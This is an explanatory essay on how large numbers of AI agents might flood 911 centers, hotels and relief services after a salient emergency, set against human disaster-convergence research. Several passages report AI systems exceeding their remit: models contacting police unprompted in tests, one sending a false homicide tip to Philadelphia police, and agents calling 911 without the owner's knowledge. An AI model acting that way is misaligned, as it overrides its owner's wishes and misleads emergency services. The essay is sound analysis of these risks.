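# Correlated mass response by AI agents to salient emergencies

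## The question, and the terms it needs

When a disaster becomes known, people, messages and goods move towards it without anyone having asked for them. Disaster researchers call this convergence. The term goes back to Fritz and Mathewson's 1957 study for the US National Academy of Sciences, and *Convergence*, an encyclopedia entry by Kelman (2013), is based on that study. Much of what arrives is help, but it can still overwhelm the people in charge. AI agents that make calls, payments and send messages for their owners may eventually add to convergence. Many of them run on copies of the same few models, so they might respond faster and more uniformly than people do. The question is whether they would, and what could keep the response in proportion.

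### A leak in a city with 100,000 agents

In a hypothetical city of 500,000 people, a valve fails at a chlorine store at 5:40 on a weekday afternoon, and the fire department posts a two-line warning. One resident in five has a personal agent with access to the owner's phone line, calendar, bank card and contacts, and with a standing instruction to look after the family and help others where possible. Nearly all of these 100,000 agents pick up the warning within seconds.

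In the first minute, one such agent looks up its owner's location, two miles from the plant, and messages the owner's parents. In the second, it calls 911 to ask whether the street is in the path of the gas, because the warning didn't include a map. While the call is in a queue, the agent books a hotel room across the river and a car to get there, then a second car because the children are still at school. In the fourth minute, it gives $20 to a relief fund and offers the owner's pickup truck to the city's volunteer line. By the fifth minute, the 911 call has dropped, so the agent calls again.

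Nobody would complain if a careful human assistant did all of these things, but they cause trouble when many agents do them at once. US emergency centers answer more than 240 million calls a year, according to NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency. In a country of about 340 million people, that is roughly 1,000 calls a day for a city of this size, or three to four every five minutes. If one agent in a hundred dials, the center receives a normal day's calls in five minutes. If only one in a thousand does, it still receives about thirty times its usual load. People breathing the gas have to wait in the same queue, while families who live upwind of it fill the hotels.

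These figures are calculated, but real centers strain at far lower numbers. Firehouse's *Artificial Intelligence Call Takers Helped 9-1-1 Center During History Chattanooga, TN, Flooding* (2025) reports that during the floods of August 12, 2025, in Chattanooga, Tennessee, hundreds of calls came in within two hours, and ring times at the county's 911 center grew to more than five times their usual length. The staff, with help from an AI call taker, still answered every call.

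Most AI systems still cannot call 911, which is one step in the scenario. A chatbot may recognize that a user is in danger and have no way to call for help. Police1's *When AI sees a crisis but cannot call 911* describes this gap to the people who run emergency call centers.

### The terms

An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions (calls, messages, purchases, code changes, driving) with little step-by-step human direction. Usage varies a good deal. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) counts any active software component that fulfills a function, even a heating controller. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) requires a language model with some autonomy and access to tools, which includes an ordinary chatbot with web search. Taking action is what matters for a mass response, so the definition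 used here includes a robotaxi but not a chatbot that drafts a letter for a person to send.

An *instance* is one running copy of a model. The city's 100,000 agents might be 100,000 instances of three or four models. Each instance has its own owner and history, but all instances of one model have the same weights. Weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how the model turns an input into an answer.

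A *receiver* is the site, service, person or computer system at which a response arrives, and its *capacity* is how much it can sort and use in a given time. Capacity includes sorting because somebody has to look at an offer of help before anyone knows that it is superfluous. Responses can exceed capacity because they are too long as well as too numerous. The cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected include German social courts, where some AI-assisted letters ran to over 4,000 pages. Capacity can also change. According to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026), New Orleans uses AI to screen some duplicate calls about vehicle crashes when no human call taker is free.

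A *salient emergency* is an event, real or false, that stands out enough for many agents to notice it at about the same time and treat it as urgent. False events count because agents can react only to reports, so a convincing hoax about the chlorine store would set off the same calls as a real emergency there.

### Acting alike, with and without agreement

A *correlated response* occurs when many agents, without agreeing to, act alike on one event because they share something, such as a model, an instruction or a news feed. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, produced one in the laboratory. Fifty instances of a GPT model, unable to communicate, repeatedly chose between two identical roads. When a daily broadcast named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes, close to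 the ideal of 60. When the broadcast also warned that many drivers would probably switch to that road, about 96% of the agents took the other one. The average trip rose to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not converge on one road. Groups of people who received the same warning stayed near an even split.

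*Coordination* requires agents to communicate so they can settle on a plan or divide the work. AI agents have done this too, using improvised channels in two incidents in 2026. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares this to the way disaster victims converge on whatever means of communication still works.

In *herding*, each agent copies what it sees the others doing. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, draws a useful distinction between behavior that spreads from agent to agent and behavior that a feature of a shared environment triggers in all of them. Hiding the agents from one another would stop only the first. In a real emergency the two would mix, since an agent that reads a relief fund's running total is reacting both to a shared cue and to other donors.

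In an *attack*, somebody directs the calls in order to do damage. The FBI's *Telephony Denial of Service Attacks Can Disrupt Emergency Call Center Operations* describes callers who hold lines open as long as possible so that legitimate calls cannot get through. The chlorine scenario might look much the same to a call taker, but the remedy differs. A center loses little by blocking a hostile caller, but blocking every personal agent would also cut off the few whose owners are lying in the gas.

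### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting harm runs as follows.

1. Receivers have limited capacity, and unneeded help uses it up.
2. One salient event reaches many agents that have the means to act.
3. Agents built on the same or similar models decide alike.
4. Left to themselves, agents do not hold back in the right numbers.
5. Nothing yet allocates them: no dispatcher chooses which agents respond, or how many.

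Therefore well-meant responses can together do harm that none of them would do alone.

Harm could follow even if premise 3 were false. People overload disaster sites even though they don't think identically, and 100,000 agents that each decided independently, with a 1% chance of dialing, would still place about 1,000 calls. Premise 3 makes the size of the response hard to predict. If a call center can absorb 100 extra calls and each agent independently dials with probability 0.1%, about 100 calls arrive, and very rarely more than 130. If instead all the agents reach the same verdict, the average over many emergencies may still be 100, but any one emergency brings either no calls or 100,000. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) makes the general point that a shared random rule is safe as long as the draws are independent, and that the danger comes from similar reasoning over a shared history.

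Premise 4 is that agents will not find such a rule, or will not carry it out. There is some experimental support for this. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave groups of four agents the target of having one third of the group take part in an activity, without consulting one another. Two of the models, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, tended to treat an identification number in the prompt as a random draw, and took part if it fell in the lowest third of its range. When all four agents had the same number, about 90% of groups were unanimous, compared with roughly 20% for independent draws. However, when each agent had its own random number, the groups did about as well as independent draws would, so the failure depended on the information the agents were given, which a designer can change. The agents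 can also respond too little, as when Gemini never took part if the prompt contained no number. In the chlorine case, that would mean nobody made the call because every agent left it to another.

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) examines small groups of agents that compete for a resource without knowing its capacity or how many of them there are. They can overload the resource when it is scarce, but overload falls to nearly zero when it is abundant. A relief fund's payment page may handle 100,000 donations easily while the 911 center fails at a few hundred calls, so premise 1 needs a separate argument for each receiver.

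Premise 2 has the least support as of late 2026. TechSpot's *Uber, DoorDash, and Airbnb reveal how few people are actually using AI* (2026) reports that each company attributes only hundreds of transactions on its platform to AI agents, against millions overall. Other measures are rising. Hale's *The EU's next chapter in AI is agentic* (2026) relays an OpenAI report of growing agent use across Europe, and Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of US adults who use AI of any kind at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August.

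### What direct evidence exists

No study or exercise appears to have tested a mass response by AI agents to an emergency. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls the collective consequences of assistants acting for users "under-explored". Some research on language models and emergencies uses the models to simulate people. *DispatchMAS* (2025) has one model play an emergency caller and another the dispatcher, and *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) puts agents through the classic bystander experiment, in which people help less when more onlookers are present. In the nearest exercise, described in Firehouse's *Building Resilience to AI's Disruptions to Emergency Response*, participants worked through scenarios of AI disrupting 911. The article warns of a flood of false reports sent as an attack,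 rather than many agents responding to a real emergency.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports the closest experiment, though it involved no emergency. Each of 16 agents had one job to submit to either of two servers, one with room for six jobs per round and the other for two. In one test the agents, all instances of GPT-6 Luna, could see how many requests each server had received and rejected in the previous round. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents chose the larger server first, the ten it rejected all moved to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting all moved back. Without these counts, the rejected agents mostly tried the larger server again, and the jobs finished sooner.

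Another test more closely resembles an emergency bulletin. A failed server had recovered, but the official status report still listed it as down, and the researchers showed the remaining agents a record of one successful request. Nine jobs were left, and the two servers had room for eight. All nine instances of Claude Haiku 5.5 went to the recovered server, which could take six, and left the other idle. The result is relevant to premises 3 and 4 because the news was correct and every agent acted on it sensibly. But these agents were trying to complete their own jobs, not to help anyone, and the experiment had 16 agents, far fewer than 100,000.

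Field evidence comes from slower events. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases, in 11 jurisdictions, of surges in demand on government services that officials or reputable outside sources attribute to AI. These were surges of paperwork over months and years, with no shared emergency to trigger them. In most cases, a language model wrote the text and a person did the rest. The researchers write that autonomous use of agents is "not yet evident". The strain so far is moderate, and their method cannot show how much of it AI caused.

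Individual AI agents have contacted authorities without being asked to. Anthropic's models tried to contact the police about apparent wrongdoing in the company's own tests, though a commentary from O'Reilly reported no known case outside research. In October 2026, Philadelphia police disclosed that an Anthropic model had sent a false homicide tip through their website during automated testing, according to Reuters' *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to police website* (2026). The police system marked the tip as spam, and it went no further. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, according to the company's account quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), so it was not responding to an emergency. The case shows that an agent can reach a real receiver, but not how many agents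 would do so.

There is no direct test, but there are four kinds of indirect evidence: observation, experiment, calculation and analogy. The observations cover human convergence on disasters, the present reach of agents, and a few incidents with robotaxi fleets, such as the cars that stopped in San Francisco's streets during the blackout of December 2025. Experiments on small groups of language models bear on premises 3 and 4, and calculations extend their results to the size of a city, using assumptions that nobody has checked at that size. The evidence for premise 1 is an analogy from human volunteers to agents. The evidence on whatever might fill the gap in premise 5 is an analogy from dispatching ambulances and fire crews to dispatching software.

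## Who and what converges on a disaster

Fritz and Mathewson defined convergence as "movement or inclination and approach toward a particular point", which is broad enough to include phone calls. Kendra and Wachtendorf (2002), in *Rebel Food…Renegade Supplies*, quote the definition and explain its accompanying categories. Money counts as goods, along with supplies and equipment. Convergence is external when it comes from outside the stricken area, like a truckload of blankets from another state, and internal when it heads for particular points within the area, as when neighbors walk to a collapsed house. In the chlorine city, nearly everything the agents sent was information or money, and most of it was internal because residents' agents all turned to the same call center, volunteer line and hotels.

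### Seven kinds of people

Fritz and Mathewson divided people who converge on a disaster into five kinds, according to their reasons for coming. Kendra and Wachtendorf saw all five in New York after the attack on the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001. Their fieldwork began within 48 hours of the attack and totaled more than 750 hours over two months, at sites including the city's emergency operations center and the supply depots. They added supporters as a sixth kind in 2002 and mourners as a seventh in 2003.

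- *Returnees* lived or worked in the area and want to get back in. In Manhattan they followed the edge of the closed zone as it shrank, looking first for information and then for their belongings.
- *The anxious* are outside the area and want news of family or friends. Relatives came to New York from around the world to search for the missing.
- *Helpers* come to assist victims or responders. A police officer from Illinois took vacation time to come, and stood guard duty.
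- *The curious* come to look. One senior official said they wanted to "touch the dust".
- *Exploiters* come for gain. Vendors sold September 11 merchandise and claimed, falsely, that part of the price went to victims' funds.
- *Supporters* stood along the West Side Highway with flags and cheered the emergency vehicles.
- *Mourners* brought flowers and candles to firehouses and to Union Square.

The kinds can overlap, since someone who comes to search for a brother may end up handing out sandwiches.

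Kendra and Wachtendorf (2003), in *Reconsidering Convergence and Converger Legitimacy in Response to the World Trade Center Disaster*, argue that getting past the barriers depended on legitimacy, which newcomers had to negotiate with those already inside. Mapping specialists from local colleges got in because officials immediately saw how they could help. Several chiropractors talked their way into the operations center and kept their access by allying themselves with the Red Cross. A group of bicycle couriers, turned away as volunteers, started their own coffee and snack run around the perimeter. Most of the volunteers who lasted needed almost no supervision.

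In 1969 the sociologist Allen Barton called the whole influx a "mass assault". Pacific Standard's *There's a Sociological Explanation for Why People Rush in to Help Communities* reports more than 12,000 volunteers after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, more than 30,000 in New York after September 11 and 60,000 after Hurricane Katrina. Most of those who come are helpers, and they can do a lot of good. After the Kobe earthquake of 1995, civilians freed as many as 90% of the survivors trapped under rubble. Fritz and Mathewson saw convergence as a major hindrance to organized relief, but later researchers also credit volunteers with having scarce skills and being close enough to act at once.

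### Why people come

People have to hear of a disaster before they can converge on it. Millions watched the attack on the World Trade Center on television, almost from the start. Kendra and Wachtendorf list the continuous coverage as one reason so many people came, along with the suddenness of the attack and the ties that the dead had to so many communities. The location also mattered, because the damage lay in a small part of a dense city where people could still get around.

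People also send supplies without waiting for a request because they mistakenly believe that survivors are too dazed to feed, house or clothe themselves. In *Images of Disaster Behavior*, Quarantelli and Dynes (1971) show that two decades of field studies contradict this belief. After a tornado struck Flint, Michigan, in 1953, people in and around the stricken area got at least two-thirds of the 927 casualties to hospitals within four hours, with almost no help from formal organizations. When a tornado in Massachusetts left about 10,000 people homeless, fewer than 5% went to the authorities for shelter. Most moved in with relatives, friends or neighbors.

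Outsiders also underestimate the resources a community still has after a disaster. After the 1964 Alaska earthquake, one Anchorage hospital received nearly all the city's casualties, but it took in only 21 people before midnight and never filled its 155 beds.

Quarantelli and Dynes mainly considered sudden disasters in American cities, and their conclusion has limits. *Material Convergence* (Holguín-Veras, Jaller and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes ordinary disasters from catastrophes, which destroy shops, warehouses and local agencies. After the 2010 Haiti earthquake, survivors depended almost entirely on supplies from outside. A sender therefore cannot assume either that help is needed or that it is superfluous. An AI agent would face the same uncertainty, and it might start with the same mistaken picture of helpless victims, since language models learn about disasters largely from what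 people have written. This is conjecture, but an inexpensive experiment could test it.

Open appeals bring people too. As Hurricane Florence approached the Carolinas in 2018, a van full of evacuated dogs and cats broke down on the interstate. The shelter workers with it posted once on Facebook, asking whether anyone nearby could bring an air-conditioned car. According to Pacific Standard, more than 55 people came, some with food, water and tools, and a mechanic tried to fix the alternator. An appeal to "anyone" gives the next person no built-in way to learn that enough people have answered.

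Some people come mainly because they cannot bear to do nothing. Lowe and Fothergill, in *A Need to Help*, interviewed 20 people who had volunteered or tried to after September 11, and three Red Cross staff who worked with such volunteers. Most of the volunteers had never done anything like it before. They described feeling compelled to act before they had any idea what to do. One woman, who had watched the towers fall from a rooftop, set out to give blood before there had been any appeal for it on television. Donors soon met the need for blood. A graphic designer reported to a triage center at Chelsea Piers, where she saw perhaps five people come in. A Korean writer, sure that families needed a translator, lied to the guards at a family center to get inside.

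A Red Cross volunteer with eight years' experience called helping "their form of therapy". If that is right, the number of volunteers depends on how distressed onlookers are and has little to do with what the site needs. Two and a half weeks after the attacks, the Red Cross had received about 22,000 offers of help and processed 15,570 volunteers.

Lowe and Fothergill interviewed people who had come forward to help and others found through them, so their interviews cannot show how common the urge to help is. A better source is a survey by Steinberg and Rooney, cited by Holguín-Veras and colleagues, which found that after September 11 about 65% of American households gave money, 27% gave goods or blood, and about 9% volunteered. More people chose the forms of help that took less effort. Other factors may explain part of that pattern, but it suggests that more people could choose the laborious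 forms if software made them as easy as a card payment.

### Goods nobody asked for

Donated goods are the best-documented example of help that recipients have to sort before they can use it. Holguín-Veras and colleagues gathered cases from 1953 to 2011, several from their own fieldwork. Many unrequested donations do help, so they object to equating "unsolicited" with "useless" and instead use three classes from the Pan American Health Organization. High-priority goods are for immediate use, low-priority goods may be useful later and need storage until then, and non-priority goods should not have been sent.

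Nobody has measured what share of cargo is non-priority, but Holguín-Veras and colleagues estimate that it exceeds half in the first weeks. They base this on guesses of 50% and 70% from logisticians who worked after the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan, and on a visit to a large depot where clothing took up 40 to 50% of the space. The individual cases are easier to trust than the percentage. A tuxedo arrived after a tornado in Arkansas, and a carnival tiger costume arrived after floods in Colombia. After the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, a director of operations at one relief organization estimated that one in 500 donated garments was usable.

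Donated medicines are better documented, partly because someone has to pay to destroy the unusable ones. *The cost of donated drugs* (Sukkar, 2009) reports that donors sent more than 4,000 tonnes of medicines to the Aceh region of Indonesia after the tsunami of December 2004. About 600 tonnes, or 15%, had expired or were about to. Destroying them cost around £1.5 million, or £2,500 a tonne.

Donated medicines are of no use until they are sorted. After the 1976 earthquake in Guatemala, at least 6,000 boxes of mixed medicines arrived, weighing about 100 tons. About 40 staff, working in short shifts, could sort at most 50 boxes a day, and at that rate the job would take four months. According to *Management of Crush Syndrome Casualties after Disasters*, more than 90% of medical items were useless because they had not been sorted. Armenia received about 5,000 tons of medicine after its 1988 earthquake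 and took six months to sort it.

Rules for donors have only partly helped. The World Health Organization (WHO) has had guidelines on drug donations since the 1990s, but *Navigating the Generosity of Medicines (Gen-MED)* still describes compliance as a persistent problem worldwide. Strict enforcement can also keep out useful drugs. WHO's *Guidelines for drug donations* (1999) mention complaints that some countries lost such drugs by applying rules, such as the requirement of a year's remaining shelf life on arrival, without the exceptions that the text allows. A filter on offers from AI agents would likewise have to balance keeping out useless offers against losing some that patients need.

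Carelessness and self-interest partly explain why people donate useless goods. Many donors never check what the site needs, and some companies want publicity or a way to clear old stock. In focus groups held by a large relief organization, donors of such goods thought that they had done nothing wrong and that finding a use for the goods was the organization's job. Relief groups would all benefit from telling the public plainly what not to send, but each fears that offended donors would give their money to a rival that had kept quiet.

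The surplus of useful goods sent to Japan after the 2011 tsunami is a better guide to how AI agents might respond to a disaster than donations of plainly useless items. People needed blankets at first, but the weather turned warm a week later and they no longer did. One distribution center held more than 700 metric tons of bottled water, enough to supply 350,000 people for a day. Most of the surplus came from established organizations with experience in disaster work. Holguín-Veras and colleagues conclude that even well-chosen supplies quickly lose their usefulness once the senders together exceed the need. An agent that reads the official list of needs before buying anything will not send something plainly useless, but 100,000 agents that read the same list may each send a blanket.

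Surplus goods also get in the way of urgent ones. The airport at Port-au-Prince normally handled about 25 flights a day. Two days after the Haiti earthquake, it had more than 120 takeoffs and landings, and at times two dozen planes were circling overhead. A French field hospital had to divert to the Dominican Republic. One plane that landed in the first 24 hours carried toys from a Thai manufacturer and a television crew to film them. The crew left, and several tons of toys stayed on the tarmac for months.

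### Convergence without travel

By 2007 people could converge on a disaster online. Hughes, Palen and colleagues (2008), in *"Site-Seeing" in Disaster*, followed online activity after the Virginia Tech shooting that April and during the Southern California wildfires that October. They found all seven kinds of convergence, but described them as activities (helping, being anxious, returning and so on) because online researchers see only traces of what somebody did, such as posts and page views, which rarely reveal who that person is. Categories based on activities suit software better than categories based on types of people, since an agent can perform the act of mourning by posting a tribute, whether or not it feels grief.

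People converged online quickly. A Wikipedia page on the shooting appeared in less than 90 minutes, before the authorities knew whether the campus was safe. Within two hours students had a Facebook group they could join to show that they were alive. Members of other groups pieced together the names of the dead during the nearly 39 hours before the university could release the full list. In California, a news station's map of the fires drew more than 1.7 million views.

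Distance no longer kept people from taking part, and Hughes and colleagues thought that only access to the technology and skill in using it limited how many could. They still judged most of this activity harmless and often useful. Some of it made no demands on the people it was directed at. Students worried about a friend would look for signs of life on instant messenger or Facebook, and if the friend had just posted something, they had no reason to call. But online tools were not always widely used. The Red Cross's Safe and Well list, where survivors could register, received only 4,092 entries in nine months that included three major crises.

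Researchers have since used far larger samples. *Dynamics of convergence behaviour in social media crisis communication* (2021) draws on about 7.5 million tweets from the Manchester bombing, the Munich shooting and Hurricane Harvey. Some of the accounts that exploited the Munich shooting may have been bots, so the convergers probably already included software.

### The seven kinds as AI agents

Each human kind has a plausible counterpart among AI agents. The comparison is an analogy, and the figures below are calculations from assumed numbers.

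Agents that act for anxious people might make the most calls. A volunteer whom Lowe and Fothergill interviewed said that two to seven relatives went from hospital to hospital looking for each missing person, and guessed that there were about 168 hospitals. No family could visit them all in a day. If five relatives each had an agent, the agents could call every hospital within minutes, making 840 calls about one person. With 1,000 people missing, each hospital would receive 5,000 calls. Almost none of these calls would be necessary if hospitals published a list of patients that agents could read, much as the Virginia Tech students read their friends' activity.

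Evacuees in 2007 returned virtually by looking at webcams and lists of damaged addresses. An evacuee's agent could also watch for the end of the evacuation order, then book a contractor, file the insurance claim and send the family's self-driving car home. These agents would all learn at the same moment that the road had opened, whereas people hear such news at different times and take a while to pack.

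Agents that try to help would donate, book hotels for evacuees and offer their owners' time or trucks. In the chlorine city, if 22% of the agents made offers, they would match within minutes the 22,000 that the Red Cross received in two and a half weeks. Robotaxis, drones and delivery robots are most like human helpers because they take up space. A robotaxi driving towards the plant to collect stranded people occupies the same lane as the fire engine. Agents might also relay information, as one San Diego resident with a following did in 2007, when he shared fire news on Twitter and answered requests from as far away as Vermont. But thousands of agents relaying the same bulletin would mostly add duplicates for somebody to sort.

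The owner would be the curious one, telling an agent "keep me posted" and then forgetting the request. An agent that reloads the county's emergency page once a minute makes 1,440 requests a day, so 100,000 agents would make 144 million a day, or about 1,700 a second. A large news site could handle that traffic, but a small county's server might fail when residents need the map.

Exploiters have the most to gain from automation. After September 11, some websites falsely reported that missing people had been found. A fraudster's agent could now write a separate false report to every family on a public list. Other fraud agents could set up fake relief funds within minutes of the first report of a disaster. These funds would also deceive honest agents, which might donate before any person had looked at the fund.

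Supporting and mourning are the weakest matches. A Facebook tribute to the Virginia Tech dead had 300,000 members three days after the shooting, without burdening the emergency services. Agents that send thanks or condolences for their owners would be just as harmless on a memorial page, but not in the inbox a fire department uses for reports of trapped people.

### Where the likeness fails

Human convergence has natural limits. People get tired, run out of vacation days and go home, and fewer come from farther away. Destro and Holguín-Veras, cited by Holguín-Veras and colleagues, found that donations of both money and goods after Hurricane Katrina fell as distance from the disaster grew. An agent that controls a ground vehicle or drone still has to get it to the scene, but other agents can call a hospital from across the country as easily as from next door, and can keep calling all night.

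Effort also filters people. Someone who gives up a day to stand in line at a volunteer center has at least decided that the disaster matters more than work. An agent can make an offer for a fraction of a cent, so its offer is not evidence that anyone made such a decision. If offering help takes almost no effort, the rate of volunteering might come closer to the 65% of households that gave money after September 11 than to the 9% that volunteered, although no survey has tested this.

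An agent may also act when its owner has not asked it to respond to that emergency. Every volunteer Lowe and Fothergill interviewed had chosen to come, and a person who dials 911 is normally worried about something. An agent with a standing instruction to look after the family may call 911 while its owner is asleep or already safe in another city. Call takers could then no longer treat a surge of calls as a sign that many people were in trouble, and a volunteer coordinator would not know whether a man listed as offering his truck knew about the offer.

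Agents would also have more trouble showing that they belonged. The Illinois officer and the chiropractors met someone in person who could assess them and let them stay. A call taker has no comparable way to judge a synthetic voice, and may treat an agent's valid warning like the thousand duplicates before it.

In some ways, agents are easier for the receiver to handle than donated goods or human volunteers. An agent can cancel a hotel booking in a second if it learns that the family no longer needs the room, whereas a truckload of blankets keeps coming even after the weather has changed. Agents are also easier to refuse. Emergency managers in New York hesitated to turn away volunteers because it looked bad, and relief workers in Japan offended donors by asking them to "postpone" their gifts. An agent has no feelings to hurt, as far as anyone knows, though its owner may still resent the refusal.

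## What happens when more help arrives than a site can use

Refusing help takes time even when nobody takes offense. Premise 1 is the more general claim that receivers have limited capacity and unneeded help uses it up. Few would dispute the limit, but it is less obvious that extra help always uses up capacity, because some volunteers bring more than they take. A police manhunt near Boston in 2013 supports the premise, and the boat evacuation of Manhattan in 2001 counts against it. The San Francisco blackout of December 2025 is the best evidence so far on how the premise applies to machines.

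### How surplus help does harm

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) teaches officials to expect trouble from trained responders who come unasked, as well as from the public. According to FEMA's *Emergency Responder Convergence*, unrequested crews can get in the way of people trying to leave and of the crews that a commander did request. Commanders can lose track of the unrequested crews and have more trouble protecting them if a second threat appears. These crews can also use up reserves that their own communities need.

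Blocked access can turn a small incident into a large one. *Converging on a Scene* (Barron, 2015) summarizes a review of six emergencies in Kenya between 1998 and 2013, including a suicide bombing, a landslide and a tanker accident. In each one, bystanders rushed in to help or to protect themselves. The crowds trampled people and kept emergency vehicles out, which increased the number of deaths and injuries. The crowds were not the only cause, because Kenya's emergency services also had little training for major incidents and few plans for them.

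Sorting and refusing help takes staff away from victims. The 40 people who opened boxes of mixed medicines in Guatemala in 1976 could have been doing other work. Volunteers need more attention than boxes because someone has to check who they are, brief them, find them a task, and feed them. Doctors who turn up on their own initiative may also treat patients in ways that conflict with the local ambulance service's rules, a practice Barron calls "medical freelancing".

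Losing track of responders mainly endangers the responders. If a wall collapses, a commander who doesn't know who was working behind it may send a crew to search for a volunteer who has already gone home, or fail to search for one who is still there.

The loss of emergency cover in the places responders leave is the hardest harm to notice, because it occurs away from the incident. When a fire crew leaves for a big incident, dispatchers normally move another crew in to cover its district. If a crew leaves without telling anyone, the dispatcher discovers the gap only when the next call comes in.

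Most AI agents have no bodies, so a collapsing wall can't kill them, but the other harms have close equivalents. Agents' calls can block phone lines as traffic blocks roads, and someone has to sort their offers of help along with everyone else's. Cover for other emergencies is at risk wherever agents in many cities depend on the same small group of people.

FEMA's *Dealing With Convergence* also mentions "unexpected benefits" of convergence, especially before state and federal help arrives. A truck that would be in the way on the third day could save lives in the first hours, when a site may have almost nothing.

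### Watertown, 2013

Shortly after midnight on April 19, 2013, police traced a stolen car to Watertown, a town next to Boston. The two men with it were the suspects in the Boston Marathon bombing four days earlier, and they attacked the officers with a gun and homemade bombs. Massachusetts' official review, the *After Action Report for the Response to the 2013 Boston Marathon Bombings* (2014), draws on interviews with more than 150 people. According to its timeline, the two sides fired more than 200 rounds in about five minutes.

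The first officers to arrive handled their weapons properly, but some who arrived near the end fired towards the suspects without necessarily having identified a target. When one suspect drove off, officers on both sides of the street shot at the car, putting each other in the line of fire. A transit police officer suffered a critical gunshot wound. His ambulance had trouble getting out because officers had parked as close as they could, some leaving their car doors open. The parked cars also obstructed police who might have chased the suspect. Soon afterwards, an officer fired at an unmarked state police pickup that someone had wrongly reported stolen. The two policemen inside were unhurt.

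Within 12 hours, more than 2,500 officers had converged on the town. They came from 116 agencies, according to WBUR's *Report's Troubling Conclusions About Marathon Bombing Manhunt* (2015). The number who dispatched themselves is not known, but the Massachusetts reviewers described it as "a significant portion" of the total.

Most of the officers obeyed a request to gather in a shopping mall parking lot. Commanders had included those who came on request in the operation, but they gave the rest no assignment or briefing and put nobody in charge of the lot. The crowd there sometimes obstructed access to the command vehicles parked alongside. Officers in the lot had food, water and toilets, while those searching houses and guarding the perimeter often went for long periods without a meal or a break. Nobody had organized a relief shift, although the town had far more police than it could use.

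As the day went on, officers began leaving the lot on their own, prompted by radio traffic, news reports or friends already in the field. At 6:42 p.m. a resident called to say that a man was hiding in the boat in his yard. More than 100 officers gathered around the house within moments, many because they had overheard the location. One thought he saw movement in the boat and fired without authority. Others assumed that the suspect was shooting at them and fired too, which the reviewers call "contagious fire". A senior officer stopped the shooting after several seconds. The suspect surrendered nearly two hours later.

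Surplus numbers explain only part of this. The officers in the first gunfight were answering a real call for help, and one man could have fired at the boat by mistake even if only ten officers had been there. But with a crowd present, his mistake set off a volley while armed police stood both in front of the house and behind it. The lack of structure mattered at least as much as the numbers, since deploying the officers whom commanders had requested caused no comparable trouble. The reviewers considered the week's overall response "a great success". Watertown is therefore good evidence that surplus help causes danger and waste, but not that it makes a response fail.

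### The boats of Lower Manhattan

On September 11, 2001, the attack on the World Trade Center trapped hundreds of thousands of people at the southern end of Manhattan. The subway had stopped, the bridges and tunnels were closed, and those who ran south reached the water. Ferries, tugs, dinner cruise boats and fishing boats came to get them. *Excerpt from American Dunkirk*, in Power & Motoryacht, gives estimates of 300,000 to 500,000 people evacuated by boat in about ten hours. The excerpt is from a book for which Kendra and Wachtendorf interviewed 100 participants. *Community Behavior and Response to Disaster* (Powers and Daily, 2010) gives a range that goes up to a million.

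Nobody had planned the boat response on 9/11. Many boats were under way before the Coast Guard called for help, and some crews learned of the call only much later. The captain of one large dinner boat was short of crew and took on two foreign tourists who had never worked on a boat. In *Retired Adm. Mike Day on 9/11* (Murray, 2026), Michael Day, the lieutenant who made the call from the harbor, recalls that he was "broadcasting into the ether" and did not expect more than 120 vessels to come.

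The simplest explanation for why the boatlift avoided the harm that surplus help can do is that most of the help was needed. The 120 boats carried at least 300,000 passengers, an average of at least 2,500 each, and most made repeated trips. Each boat also brought its own crew and fuel, took people off the crowded piers, and then left, whereas a volunteer who walks into a disaster site usually stays there and needs looking after. On the way back, the boats carried firefighters, paramedics and supplies.

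The work was also easy to divide among boats. A captain could see the crowd on the seawall and needed no briefing to know what to do. The University of Delaware's *On 9/11, America's Dunkirk* (2016) describes crews spray-painting destinations such as "Hoboken" on signs so that passengers knew where they were going. Boats had to avoid collisions, but one boat's trip to New Jersey did not depend on what another was doing in Brooklyn.

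The volunteers were mostly skilled, and the officials had reason to trust them. Day gave his account the following April in the U.S. Coast Guard's oral history *Attack on America*. He worked from a 200-foot boat belonging to the harbor pilots, who guide ships into port and deal with the tug captains every day. The professional captains held Coast Guard licenses. Day did not compare this with the land side, but a fire commander at the towers probably knew nothing comparable about the people who walked up with shovels.

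The evacuation was unplanned, but Day and others did exert some control over it. In his first hours on the water, Day heard people shouting for help on every radio channel and saw severely overloaded boats. He set up marshalling areas, including one near Governors Island where tugs waited in rows until he called them in, one or two at a time. He put Coast Guard staff with radios on the main piers, including a civilian marine inspector who knew how many people each type of boat could safely carry. He got a list of evacuation points and helicopter pads from a guidebook to the previous year's tall ships festival. The pilots had a string of yachts towed out of a small marina to make room. The police agreed to let people walk across the Brooklyn Bridge, which reduced the number who needed a boat.

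Even so, the boats crisscrossed the harbor while Day tried to direct each of them by radio. A chief petty officer, Jamie Wilson, suggested giving every boat one fixed route to run back and forth. Day told Murray that things settled down after that, and captains needed to call only if something went wrong. The fixed routes also reduced the risk of collisions.

More ambulances came that day than were needed, but they waited at a distance. Day remembers hearing that about 40 were lined up at Ellis Island and that more were waiting in Brooklyn. The wave of injured people they had come for never arrived. The ambulances may have left gaps in cover elsewhere, but they didn't block anyone at the piers because they were across the water.

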